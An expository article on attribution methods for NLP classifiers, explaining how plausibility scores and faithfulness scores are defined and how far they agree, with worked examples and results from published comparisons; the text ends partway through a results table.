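# Plausibility scores and faithfulness scores for the same attribution methods: how far they agree

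## Attribution methods and the two scores they receive

An attribution method gives each part of an input a number for its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. With a text classifier, the parts are words, and software usually shows the numbers as a heat map over the text. Developers use these methods because the models are too large to understand by inspection. The basic version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in most of the early comparisons, has 110 million parameters, and reading them one by one gives no hint of why the model classified a particular review as negative.

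Attribution methods often give different results for the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common methods on a BERT classifier and a single sentence from a film review. One method rated the word "eastwood" the most important in the sentence, two rated it the least important, and one ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates actors' names with particular verdicts can't tell from these results whether it does.

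Researchers score the explanations in two ways. A plausibility score measures the overlap between an explanation and a human rationale, which is the set of words (or, for images, regions) that a person marked as the reason for a label. A faithfulness score measures how well the explanation identifies what the model relied on, usually by erasing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. The same method applied to the same classifier can receive both scores.

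### What a text classifier puts out

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, such as *positive* and *negative* for film reviews, and gives each label a probability. In an invented example, a classifier reads "a dull film, Friday" and gives *negative* a probability of 0.90. An attribution method rates how much each of the four words mattered to that probability.

Inside the model, the first step is to look up a vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). This vector, the embedding, has 768 numbers in the basic BERT. The network transforms the embeddings layer by layer and ends with one raw score per class, the logit, which a final function squeezes into a probability. For two classes Bastings and colleagues write this as

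$$p(c \mid x_{1:n}) = \sigma\big(f_c(x_{1:n})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x_{1:n}$ are the embeddings of the $n$ tokens and $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$. A logit of 2.2 corresponds to the 0.90 of the example.

### Gradient methods

A gradient is a rate of change. If one nudges a single coordinate $k$ of the embedding of word $i$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the class score moves by roughly the partial derivative times the nudge:

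$$f_c(x + \Delta) \approx f_c(x) + \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{ik}}\,\Delta .$$

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses this approximation to justify gradients as explanations, because a derivative near zero means that the output hardly changes with that coordinate. Gradient methods need little compute, since one backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all words.

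*Saliency* takes the absolute value of each derivative, $|\partial f_c / \partial x_{ik}|$. It measures only sensitivity, not the size of the coordinate $x_{ik}$.

*Input×gradient* multiplies the derivative by the coordinate, $x_{ik}\,\partial f_c/\partial x_{ik}$, to estimate what that coordinate adds to the output. In a linear model, $f = \sum_k w_k x_k$, the derivative is the weight $w_k$, and the product $w_k x_k$ is exactly what the coordinate adds. In a deep network, the product only approximates this contribution.

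*Integrated gradients* deals with a failure of both. A model that is already nearly certain barely reacts to small nudges, so the gradient can be close to zero even for a word that decided the outcome. (The slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.90 and about 0.001 at 0.999.) The method therefore starts from an uninformative baseline input $b$, walks in $m$ small steps along the straight line to the real input, and averages the gradients on the way. In the form that Bastings and colleagues use, word $i$ receives

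$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)\cdot (x_i - b_i).$$

With enough steps, the word scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. Researchers can choose any baseline, and have used the zero vector, the average embedding, and the embeddings of the padding, mask and unknown-word tokens.

Another variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative gradients at certain points during the backward pass. Studies also differ in whether they differentiate the logit, the probability or the training loss. In experiments by Bastings and colleagues, the choice between logit and probability made a large difference only to integrated gradients.

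### Collapsing a vector to one number per word

A reader wants one number for "dull", and a gradient method delivers 768. Somebody has to decide how to reduce them. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compare the two usual options. Writing $u_{ik}$ for the score of coordinate $k$ of word $i$ and $d$ for the number of coordinates, these are

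$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} u_{ik}, \qquad\qquad L_2 \text{ norm: } \sqrt{\sum_{k} u_{ik}^2}.$$

The choice between the mean and the L2 norm can reverse a ranking. Suppose embeddings had three coordinates, and one word had the gradient (0.8, −0.7, −0.1) and another (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The output is far more sensitive to the first word, but its mean is 0 because the positive and negative entries cancel. The second word has a mean of 0.1, so it ranks higher. The L2 norms are about 1.07 and 0.17, which puts the first word higher.

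The cancellation shows up in real data. On sentence pairs with human rationales, Zaman and Belinkov gave input×gradient a plausibility score of 0.395 with the mean and 0.651 with the L2 norm, using the same classifiers and gradients, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Saliency scored 0.653 either way because it uses absolute values, which can't cancel. Bastings and colleagues found the same effect when testing faithfulness. They trained BERT classifiers to rely on artificial words planted in the texts and counted how many of those words each method ranked at the top. The plain gradient ranked 87 to 100 per cent of them at the top with the L2 norm, but only 34 to 46 per cent with the mean.

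That result does not hold for every architecture. On an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, the L2 norm found only about half of the planted words in most tests that used two. For single planted words in a collection of toxic comments, the mean did better than the L2 norm, 59 per cent against 37.

A drawback of the L2 norm is that it is never negative, so a word that is strong evidence against *negative* gets the same kind of score as a word that is evidence for it. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) accepts this loss of polarity because, it argues, summing the entries of a gradient makes little sense. For input×gradient, the sum makes more sense because it is the dot product of gradient and embedding, which estimates the word's total contribution, including its sign. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision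 lists* (2020) lists this dot product, the L2 norm and the sum as common practice. The mean is the dot product divided by $d$, so it ranks the words of a text identically. "Input×gradient" therefore names at least two methods, and a reported score for it means little unless the aggregation is also stated.

### Perturbation and local approximation

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the model. They change the input and record the output.

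*Occlusion* replaces one word at a time with a neutral baseline and takes the drop in the output as that word's importance. In the invented example, the probability of *negative* falls from 0.90 to 0.85 when "dull" is replaced and to 0.30 when "Friday" is replaced, so occlusion gives "dull" a score of 0.05 and "Friday" a score of 0.60.

Removing one word at a time gives misleading scores when either of two words is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 for "a dull, boring film" if at least one of the adjectives is present, and 0.50 if both are missing. Occlusion gives both adjectives a score of zero. *Shapley sampling*, named after a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain, avoids this problem. It starts from an empty text, adds the words one by one in a random order, records how much each word changes the output when added, and averages these changes over many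 orders. Whichever adjective is added first raises the output by 0.40 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.20. The method samples orders because a text of 20 words has more than two quintillion of them; Zaman and Belinkov use 25 samples per text.

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of a text with random words masked or deleted, runs the classifier on all of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. A word's importance is its fitted weight. LIME assumes that even a complicated classifier is roughly linear near the original text. Its results also depend on the number of copies. Zaman and Belinkov use 50, while Bastings and colleagues try 100, 1,000 and 3,000. They report a clear gain from 100 to 1,000, mostly on longer texts or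 with more complex planted cues, and little further gain from 3,000. Some authors classify LIME as a perturbation method, and others put it in a separate class called simplification.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured how much computation attribution methods need for a BERT classifier on short sentence pairs, in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. LIME took about 4 times as much as saliency, occlusion about 12 times as much, and Shapley sampling over 300 times as much.

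### Attention weights

Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's large language models, compute attention weights as they run. In each layer, the network rebuilds the vector at every position as a weighted average of information from the positions it can draw on. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They can be read as importance scores by looking up how much weight each input word receives at the position from which the model makes its prediction, typically averaging over the several sets of weights ("heads") in a layer. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) does this with language models that answer a classification question in words. It computes raw attention, saliency and input×gradient for the word that names the label.

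Raw attention weights are hard to trace to individual words because, after the first layer, the vector at the position of "dull" also contains information from surrounding words. Weight on that position in layer 10 may therefore reflect information that came from "Friday". DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, suspect that this mixing is why attention explains predictions badly.

*Attention rollout*, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the mixing back to the input. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads. Each layer also passes every vector on unchanged alongside the attention output, and rollout represents this by mixing in the identity matrix $I$. It then multiplies the layers together:

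$$\tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)}\,\tilde A^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}.$$

The row of $R$ for the predicting position contains one number per input token. Neither raw attention nor rollout depends on the class being explained. The model computes the attention weights before any class score, so each method gives the same explanation for *negative* as for *positive*, and neither can show that a word counts against a label.

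### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) established the field's working distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and they consider this possibly the worst case. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need one.

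### Human rationales and the plausibility scores

Plausibility scores need texts on which people have marked their reasons. DeYoung and colleagues collected seven such datasets into one benchmark, ERASER. The annotators' instructions shape what counts as a reason. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence if the pair was labeled entailment, and at least one in each sentence if it was labeled contradiction. For pairs labeled neutral, they could highlight words only in the second sentence.

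People agree fairly well on these markings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 between single annotators and the majority of three on e-SNLI, and 0.62 on a dataset of commonsense questions. But many rationales are incomplete, since an annotator may stop after finding enough evidence for a label. The original rationales cover about 7 per cent of the text in ERASER's validation set of film reviews, but the share was 19 per cent when DeYoung and colleagues had 50 reviews marked exhaustively. An explanation therefore loses points for highlighting good evidence that the original annotator skipped.

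Three plausibility scores are common, and higher is better for all of them. *Token F1* compares two sets of words, the highlighted set $R$ and the human rationale $H$:

$$P = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|}, \qquad Q = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, and recall $Q$ is the share of marked words that are also highlighted. An attribution method produces a score for each word, so computing $P$ and $Q$ requires a rule for choosing which words to highlight. The usual rule highlights the $k$ words with the highest scores. Fayyaz and colleagues set $k$ for each text to the number of words that people marked in it.

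*Average precision* needs no cut-off. It goes down the ranking word by word and computes precision and recall at each depth $n$:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (Q_n - Q_{n-1})\,P_n .$$

Only the depths where a marked word appears count toward the score. If people marked two words and the method ranks them first and fourth, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/4 = 0.75. Mean average precision is the average of this score over all texts in a dataset. The figures of 0.395 and 0.651 above are mean average precision scores. DeYoung and colleagues report a similar measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

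*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked marked word has a higher importance score than a randomly picked unmarked word, with ties counting half.

These scores are hard to interpret without a random baseline, the score that randomly assigned importance values receive. The baseline is always 0.5 for AUROC, but for mean average precision it depends on how much of the text people marked. Atanasova and colleagues report random baselines for mean average precision of 0.08 for film reviews, where annotators marked 56 of 835 tokens on average, 0.30 for e-SNLI (5 of 27) and 0.57 for tweets (10 of 20). A score of 0.55 would therefore be far above chance on the reviews but slightly below it on the tweets.

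People marked reasons for the correct label, so Fayyaz and colleagues compute plausibility on explanations of that label. They compute faithfulness on explanations of the label that the model predicted. When the model is wrong, the two scores therefore apply to explanations of different outputs.

### The faithfulness scores

Most faithfulness scores rest on erasure: if the highlighted words mattered to the model, then taking them away should change its output. DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER's two scores on this idea. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

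$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when one removes the highlighted words, and higher is better. A negative value means that removing the words raised the probability. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only the highlighted words, and lower is better. The name is confusing because a high sufficiency score means that the words were not sufficient.

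Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. In "a dull, boring film", highlighting only "dull" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 if the word on its own still yields 0.90, but it also gives a comprehensiveness of 0, as bad as highlighting nothing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It treats this as a difference in what one requires of a faithful explanation, not as measurement error.

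Both scores again require a cut-off. ERASER's simple version sets $k$ to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, which lets a little human judgement into a score that is supposed to be about the model. The alternative averages over several cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and compute

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\Big( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \Big),$$

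where $|\mathcal{B}| = 5$ is the number of cut-offs and $r_k$ contains the tokens up to cut-off $k$. They call this the area over the perturbation curve. Sufficiency has an analogous average, and the directions stay as they were. On short texts the smallest cut-offs add little: 5 per cent of a 16-token sentence pair is less than one token.

Atanasova and colleagues measure the area *under* a curve instead, and the direction flips. They mask 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the tokens in order of importance, measure at each step how well the classifier still does on the whole dataset, and take the area under the resulting line. A good ranking makes performance collapse early, so lower is better. (The formula in their paper subtracts the masked performance from the original, which would make higher better. Their results and captions follow the lower-is-better reading, as do Dhaini,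 Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, a software package for comparing attribution methods.)

The *flip rate* is cruder and easier to picture. It is the share of predictions that change label when the highlighted words are masked, and higher is better. Fayyaz and colleagues mask as many words as people marked in the text, so the number is the same for every method. In a two-class task, a drop in the original label's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a flip, but a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

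Deleting words produces texts unlike anything the model saw in training, and some newer scores try to reduce this problem. *Soft* comprehensiveness and sufficiency randomly perturb each token's embedding by an amount that depends on its importance score, so no word is removed entirely and no cut-off is needed. Dhaini and colleagues use only the soft pair. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) lists both the hard and the soft pair for hate speech classifiers, while *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still uses ERASER's original definitions. Zaman and Belinkov avoid erasure by feeding a multilingual model a sentence and its translation, matching up the words, and computing the rank correlation between the two sets of importance scores. They treat a higher correlation as better, reasoning that a faithful method should explain two equivalent inputs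 alike.

### Both scores on one sentence

The invented review, "a dull film, Friday", illustrates the definitions. The classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being negative. This probability falls to 0.85 without "dull" and to 0.30 without "Friday". It is 0.40 with "dull" alone and 0.88 with "Friday" alone. Method A highlights "dull", which is also the human rationale, and method B highlights "Friday". For the two scores that need a full ranking, we assume that method A ranks "dull" first and method B ranks it second, behind "Friday".

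| Score | Better when | Method A ("dull") | Method B ("Friday") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | higher | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average precision | higher | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | higher | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| Prediction flips without the word | yes | no | yes |

Method A does better on every plausibility score, while method B does better on every faithfulness score. This is a dissociation, a case where one kind of score is high and the other low, or where the two rank methods differently. Method B's average precision of 0.50 is slightly below chance, because with one marked word among four, a random ranking averages (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) / 4 ≈ 0.52.

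Method B could well be occlusion, which gave "Friday" 0.60 and "dull" 0.05 earlier. These numbers must equal the two comprehensiveness scores, because occlusion and comprehensiveness do the same subtraction when only one word is highlighted. If both erase words in the same way, no other method can score higher than occlusion on one-word comprehensiveness.

The classifier has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but that people would not accept as a reason for it. Perhaps the bad reviews in its training set tended to be posted on Fridays. Method A's explanation would reassure a developer that the model classifies reviews sensibly, while method B's would prompt the developer to check the training data. If the model had relied on "dull" instead, with the probabilities for the two words swapped, method A would have done better on all six rows.

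## When the two scores should agree and when they should differ

Whether a plausibility score and a faithfulness score agree depends partly on how much the model relies on the same words people would, which neither score measures.

Let $H$ be the set of words that people marked, $M$ the set that the model used, and $E$ the set that an attribution method highlights. Plausibility is the overlap of $E$ with $H$. Faithfulness would ideally be the overlap of $E$ with $M$, but researchers can't observe the model's decision process directly, so they have to use proxies, which rest on different assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Treating $M$ as a set of words is also a simplification, because it assumes that each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. The earlier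 example of "a dull, boring film" violates it.

### A ten-word example

In the invented review "A dull, boring, clumsy, lifeless film, seen Friday in Leeds", people mark the four adjectives as the reason for the label *negative*. We assume that the model also used exactly four words and that every method must highlight four. The table shows how many words each of four possible highlights shares with $H$, and with $M$ under three assumptions about the model.

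| Highlight ($E$) | Shared with $H$ | Shared with $M$ if the model used the four adjectives | Shared with $M$ if it used "clumsy", "lifeless", "Friday", "Leeds" | Shared with $M$ if it used "seen Friday in Leeds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, boring, clumsy, lifeless | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| clumsy, lifeless, Friday, Leeds | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| seen, Friday, in, Leeds | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a, film, clumsy, Friday | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

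If the model used the four adjectives, $M$ equals $H$, so the two counts are always the same. Any gap between the scores must then come from the measurements.

If $M$ half overlaps $H$, highlighting "clumsy" and "lifeless" raises both scores. If the method's other two highlights are "dull" and "boring", they raise only plausibility, while "Friday" and "Leeds" would raise only faithfulness. A perfectly faithful highlight therefore gets a token F1 of 0.5 here, and a method could score higher only by being less faithful.

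If the model used "seen Friday in Leeds", $M$ and $H$ share no words, so a word selected from one cannot count toward the other. A perfect score on either plausibility or faithfulness therefore means zero on the other.

There are 210 ways to highlight four of the ten words. Across all of them, the correlation between the two counts is 1 when $M$ equals $H$, 0.17 when they half overlap and −0.67 when they are disjoint. For a text of $n$ words, with $p = |H|/n$ and $q = |M|/n$, it is

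$$r = \frac{|H \cap M|/n - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

The sign depends on whether $H$ and $M$ share more words than two random sets of the same sizes, which would share 1.6 words on average in this example.

Real methods don't highlight at random, though, and this matters most when $M$ and $H$ are disjoint. The fourth highlight in the table includes "a" and "film", which neither the people nor the model used, so the second highlight does better on both scores even if the model ignored every adjective. In long texts, most words belong to neither set, so a higher score on one measure has little tendency to go with a lower score on the other. With 100 words instead of ten, the correlation of −0.67 shrinks to −0.04. If methods differ mainly in how many irrelevant words they highlight, the two scores will rank them alike. Agreement between the scores therefore doesn't prove that the model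 uses the evidence people use.

In most cases, the evidence a model uses probably overlaps only partly with the evidence people mark. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), erasing the regions that people had marked affected an image classifier's output far more than erasing random regions of the same area, so the classifier did use some of what people marked. But some masks that matched the human ones less closely caused larger drops in the output. This is partly due to mask size, since a mask over the full image erases everything.

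### Why human approval cannot measure faithfulness

People judge an explanation by comparing $E$ with $H$, their own idea of a good reason, without access to $M$. Suppose one model relies on the four adjectives and another on "seen Friday in Leeds", and a method highlights the adjectives for both. People would approve of both explanations equally, although the second is entirely wrong about its model.

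This is the core of Jacovi and Goldberg's case against using human judgement to evaluate faithfulness. They conclude that people can't annotate $M$, for the same reason that people can't judge $E$ against it, and that a faithfulness test shouldn't depend on the correct labels. A method should explain a wrong prediction as well as a right one, and a test built on correct labels brings in people's expectations about what the model should have done.

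They also reject a more practical test: whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them. In their counterexample, an imaginary system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust correct predictions more often and make better decisions. The explanations are useful even though they don't show which words the model relied on. Any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy would help users in this way.

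Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), gives a fictional example where $E$ equals $H$ but neither matches $M$. A model has two components. The first is trained to imitate human rationales and selects words from a review, and the second classifies the review from those words alone. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first component decides the review is *negative* because "Iran" goes with bad reviews in its training data, then passes "disappointed" to the second component. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the verdict. The example shows how training for plausibility could hide a shortcut instead of removing it.

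Other work makes the same objection to plausibility scores. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that these scores test explanations against prior knowledge that is independent of the model, so they penalise a method for correctly reporting that a model relies on a feature such as texture. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, reports the criticism that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

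### Do accurate models use what people use?

The argument shows that approval by itself contains no information about $M$. Approval and faithfulness may still be related, because $M$ and $H$ may overlap. One could argue that a model that performs well probably uses much of what people use. For example, there are a limited number of ways to tell that a review is negative, so a highlight that misses all of them has probably missed $M$ too.

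The reply is most convincing when researchers build the data to make it true. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated images of three to ten geometric objects, placed at random on a uniform grey surface. The model answers questions about them, such as what colour an object is. Since the background contains no information, a model that answers correctly must have used the objects, and the objects the question concerns can stand in for $M$. Arras and colleagues state that this does not carry over to photographs. Image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and have found a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape.

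A language model's correct prediction doesn't guarantee a plausible attribution. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) describe a sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". Their model correctly predicted that a singular verb would follow. The grammatical subject is "fact", but all three gradient methods they tried pointed to "recovery". The example alone doesn't show whether the model used the wrong noun to reach the right answer or the three related methods made the same mistake.

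Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, tested the reply on a larger scale, using models that answer questions about the same kind of generated image. Across models, accuracy barely correlated with the average plausibility of the explanations (0.14 ± 0.19). They then grouped 4 million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was, as measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5 per cent for the least plausible to about 90 per cent for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness.

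This only partly supports the reply. When these models were right, they seem to have used roughly the same information a person would. But a developer could only see that after sorting the explanations by faithfulness, so plausibility scores couldn't have replaced faithfulness scores.

If the reply is right, better models should also match people more closely, but the evidence is mostly against this. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, compared 16 language models of different sizes with rationales from six demographic groups. Larger models generally predicted labels better, but token F1 against the human rationales mostly fell as model size increased. The fall was significant on all three datasets with attention rollout. With layer-wise relevance propagation, a gradient-based method, it was significant on one dataset, and the score rose on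 another.

The pattern is similar for images. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, computed saliency maps for 84 image classifiers and compared them with maps of what people considered important. The best match reached 38 per cent of the level of agreement between people. The most accurate network (85.8 per cent) reached only 22 per cent, the same as a network with 63 per cent accuracy. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, find that the match improved with accuracy up to a point, then dropped steeply as networks began to use background textures and text labels in the images.

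However, all of these comparisons are between $E$ and $H$, so a falling score could mean either that larger models use different evidence or that attribution methods describe larger models less faithfully. Studies of stated reasons avoid attribution methods. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared language models with people on ethical judgements and found that Gemini matched people's verdicts almost as often as Claude did, but its stated reasons differed from people's much more than Claude's did. But the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdicts.

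So the reply justifies expecting some overlap between $M$ and $H$, especially for correct answers on simple tasks, but it gives no way to know how much there is for a particular model.

### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between models, tasks and inputs. The correlation between plausibility and faithfulness can vary in the same way, and researchers can compute it over three units.

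Comparing the two scores across methods on one model shows a developer whether the most plausible method is also the most faithful. Comparing them across models with one method shows whether that method is more faithful on models whose explanations look more human. Comparing them across inputs, with the model and method fixed, shows whether a plausible explanation of a particular text is more likely to be faithful than an implausible one.

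These correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose three methods explain one model's predictions on three texts, with plausibility given first and faithfulness second, and higher better for both:

| Method | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.6 |

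Along each row the correlation is +1, possibly because text 3 contains one blunt word that people mark, the model uses and every method finds more easily. Down each column, and between the averages, the correlation is −1. A developer who picks the most plausible method therefore gets A, the least faithful of the three, but is right to trust A's more plausible explanations over its less plausible ones. Pooling all nine pairs gives −0.60, which is not useful for either decision. If the columns were three models instead of three texts, the same numbers would give a positive correlation across models and a negative one across methods.

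Statisticians call such a reversal between a population and its subgroups Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is more common than people think and most likely when someone draws conclusions about one level from data on another. Something close to it occurs with attribution methods. In parts of Ding and Koehn's comparison, one architecture did worst on both scores, and the most plausible method on that architecture could be the least faithful.

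The correlation between automatic scores and human ratings can depend on whether researchers compare whole systems or single outputs. For machine translation into English, the automatic score BLEU correlates above 0.9 with human ratings across systems but below 0.5 across single segments, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019). In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), by contrast, every correlation between automatic scores and human ratings was significant across sentences, but most were not significant across systems.

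### How little a handful of methods can show

Most studies that score the same methods for both plausibility and faithfulness compare fewer than a dozen methods. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two scores put the methods in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. A correlation is conventionally called significant if unrelated rankings would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, no more than 5 per cent of the time.

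With only three methods, a rank correlation between plausibility and faithfulness scores cannot be statistically significant. Three methods have six possible orders, so two unrelated scores would rank them identically one time in six, and either identically or in exactly reverse order one time in three. Four methods have 24 orders, and perfect agreement or reversal still happens by chance 8 per cent of the time. With five methods, only a perfect correlation is significant.

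Six methods can be ranked in 720 orders, and 24 of these (3.3 per cent) give a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction. The next possible value, 0.83, raises the share to 5.8 per cent, so 0.89 is the threshold at the 5 per cent level. With nine methods the threshold is 0.70. A correlation of 0.60 across nine methods would fall below it but would not show that the scores are unrelated, because the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9, even before allowing for errors in the scores themselves.

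Testing more texts makes each method's average more precise but doesn't add any methods to the comparison. Repeating the comparison on other models can show that the order of these methods is stable, but it provides little evidence about other methods. There are also often fewer independent comparisons than rows in a table. For example, saliency and two versions of input×gradient all start from the same derivatives, so they are likely to succeed and fail together.

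Showing that the two scores rank one pair of methods differently takes far less evidence. Testing two methods on enough texts can show that, for a given model, one is reliably more plausible and the other reliably more faithful. That would disprove the rule that the more plausible method is always the more faithful one, but it wouldn't show how often the rule fails.

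## Gradient and perturbation methods compared on the same classifiers

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison of gradient and perturbation methods on both plausibility and faithfulness. They used three datasets with human rationales: the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, film reviews, and tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. The e-SNLI training set had 549,367 sentence pairs, while the film review training set had only 1,399 reviews. The test sets had 9,824 pairs, 199 reviews and 2,748 tweets.

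On each dataset they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which slides windows of a few words over the text and keeps the strongest response to each learned pattern. They trained each combination five times from different random starting points, for a total of 45 classifiers, and averaged the scores over the five runs. BERT was the best classifier on all three datasets, with test F1 scores of 0.89 for sentence pairs, 0.86 for reviews and 0.78 for tweets. The CNN scored 0.77, 0.77 and 0.73 in the same order. The LSTM did about as well as the CNN except on the long film reviews, where it scored 0.57.

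They explained all of these classifiers with nine method variants: Shapley sampling, LIME, occlusion, and two versions (mean and L2 norm) of each of three gradient methods, saliency, input×gradient and guided backpropagation. The table gives the mean average precision against human rationales (higher is better), then the area under the masking curve (lower is better).

| Variant | BERT, e-SNLI | BERT, reviews | BERT, tweets | CNN, e-SNLI | CNN, reviews | CNN, tweets |
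|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.297 / 56.05 | 0.079 / 49.26 | 0.573 / 56.45 | 0.297 / 56.05 | 0.079 / 49.26 | 0.573 / 56.45 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 / 56.05 | 0.168 / 65.84 | 0.716 / 52.99 | 0.471 / 51.78 | 0.119 / 59.69 | 0.789 / 64.72 |
| LIME | 0.465 / 48.14 | 0.127 / 59.04 | 0.745 / 42.17 | 0.466 / 56.16 | 0.125 / 59.09 | 0.737 / 65.78 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 / 55.24 | 0.091 / 69.00 | 0.710 / 52.23 | 0.487 / 54.32 | 0.090 / 59.86 | 0.760 / 61.17 |
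| Saliency, mean | 0.614 / 37.98 | 0.187 / 49.32 | 0.725 / 39.20 | 0.600 / 34.26 | 0.114 / 49.61 | 0.816 / 35.70 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.615 / 38.01 | 0.188 / 49.05 | 0.726 / 39.29 | 0.600 / 34.16 | 0.115 / 49.04 | 0.815 / 35.67 |
| Input×gradient, mean | 0.356 / 56.98 | 0.118 / 64.47 | 0.620 / 55.52 | 0.435 / 47.06 | 0.121 / 62.05 | 0.736 / 64.45 |
| Input×gradient, L2 | 0.624 / 37.05 | 0.193 / 50.22 | 0.774 / 37.04 | 0.580 / 31.55 | 0.113 / 49.20 | 0.774 / 35.86 |
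| Guided backprop., mean | 0.340 / 53.43 | 0.109 / 67.68 | 0.589 / 57.56 | 0.269 / 47.68 | 0.076 / 67.03 | 0.501 / 44.93 |
| Guided backprop., L2 | 0.615 / 38.01 | 0.189 / 49.47 | 0.726 / 39.26 | 0.600 / 34.16 | 0.114 / 49.80 | 0.815 / 35.60 |

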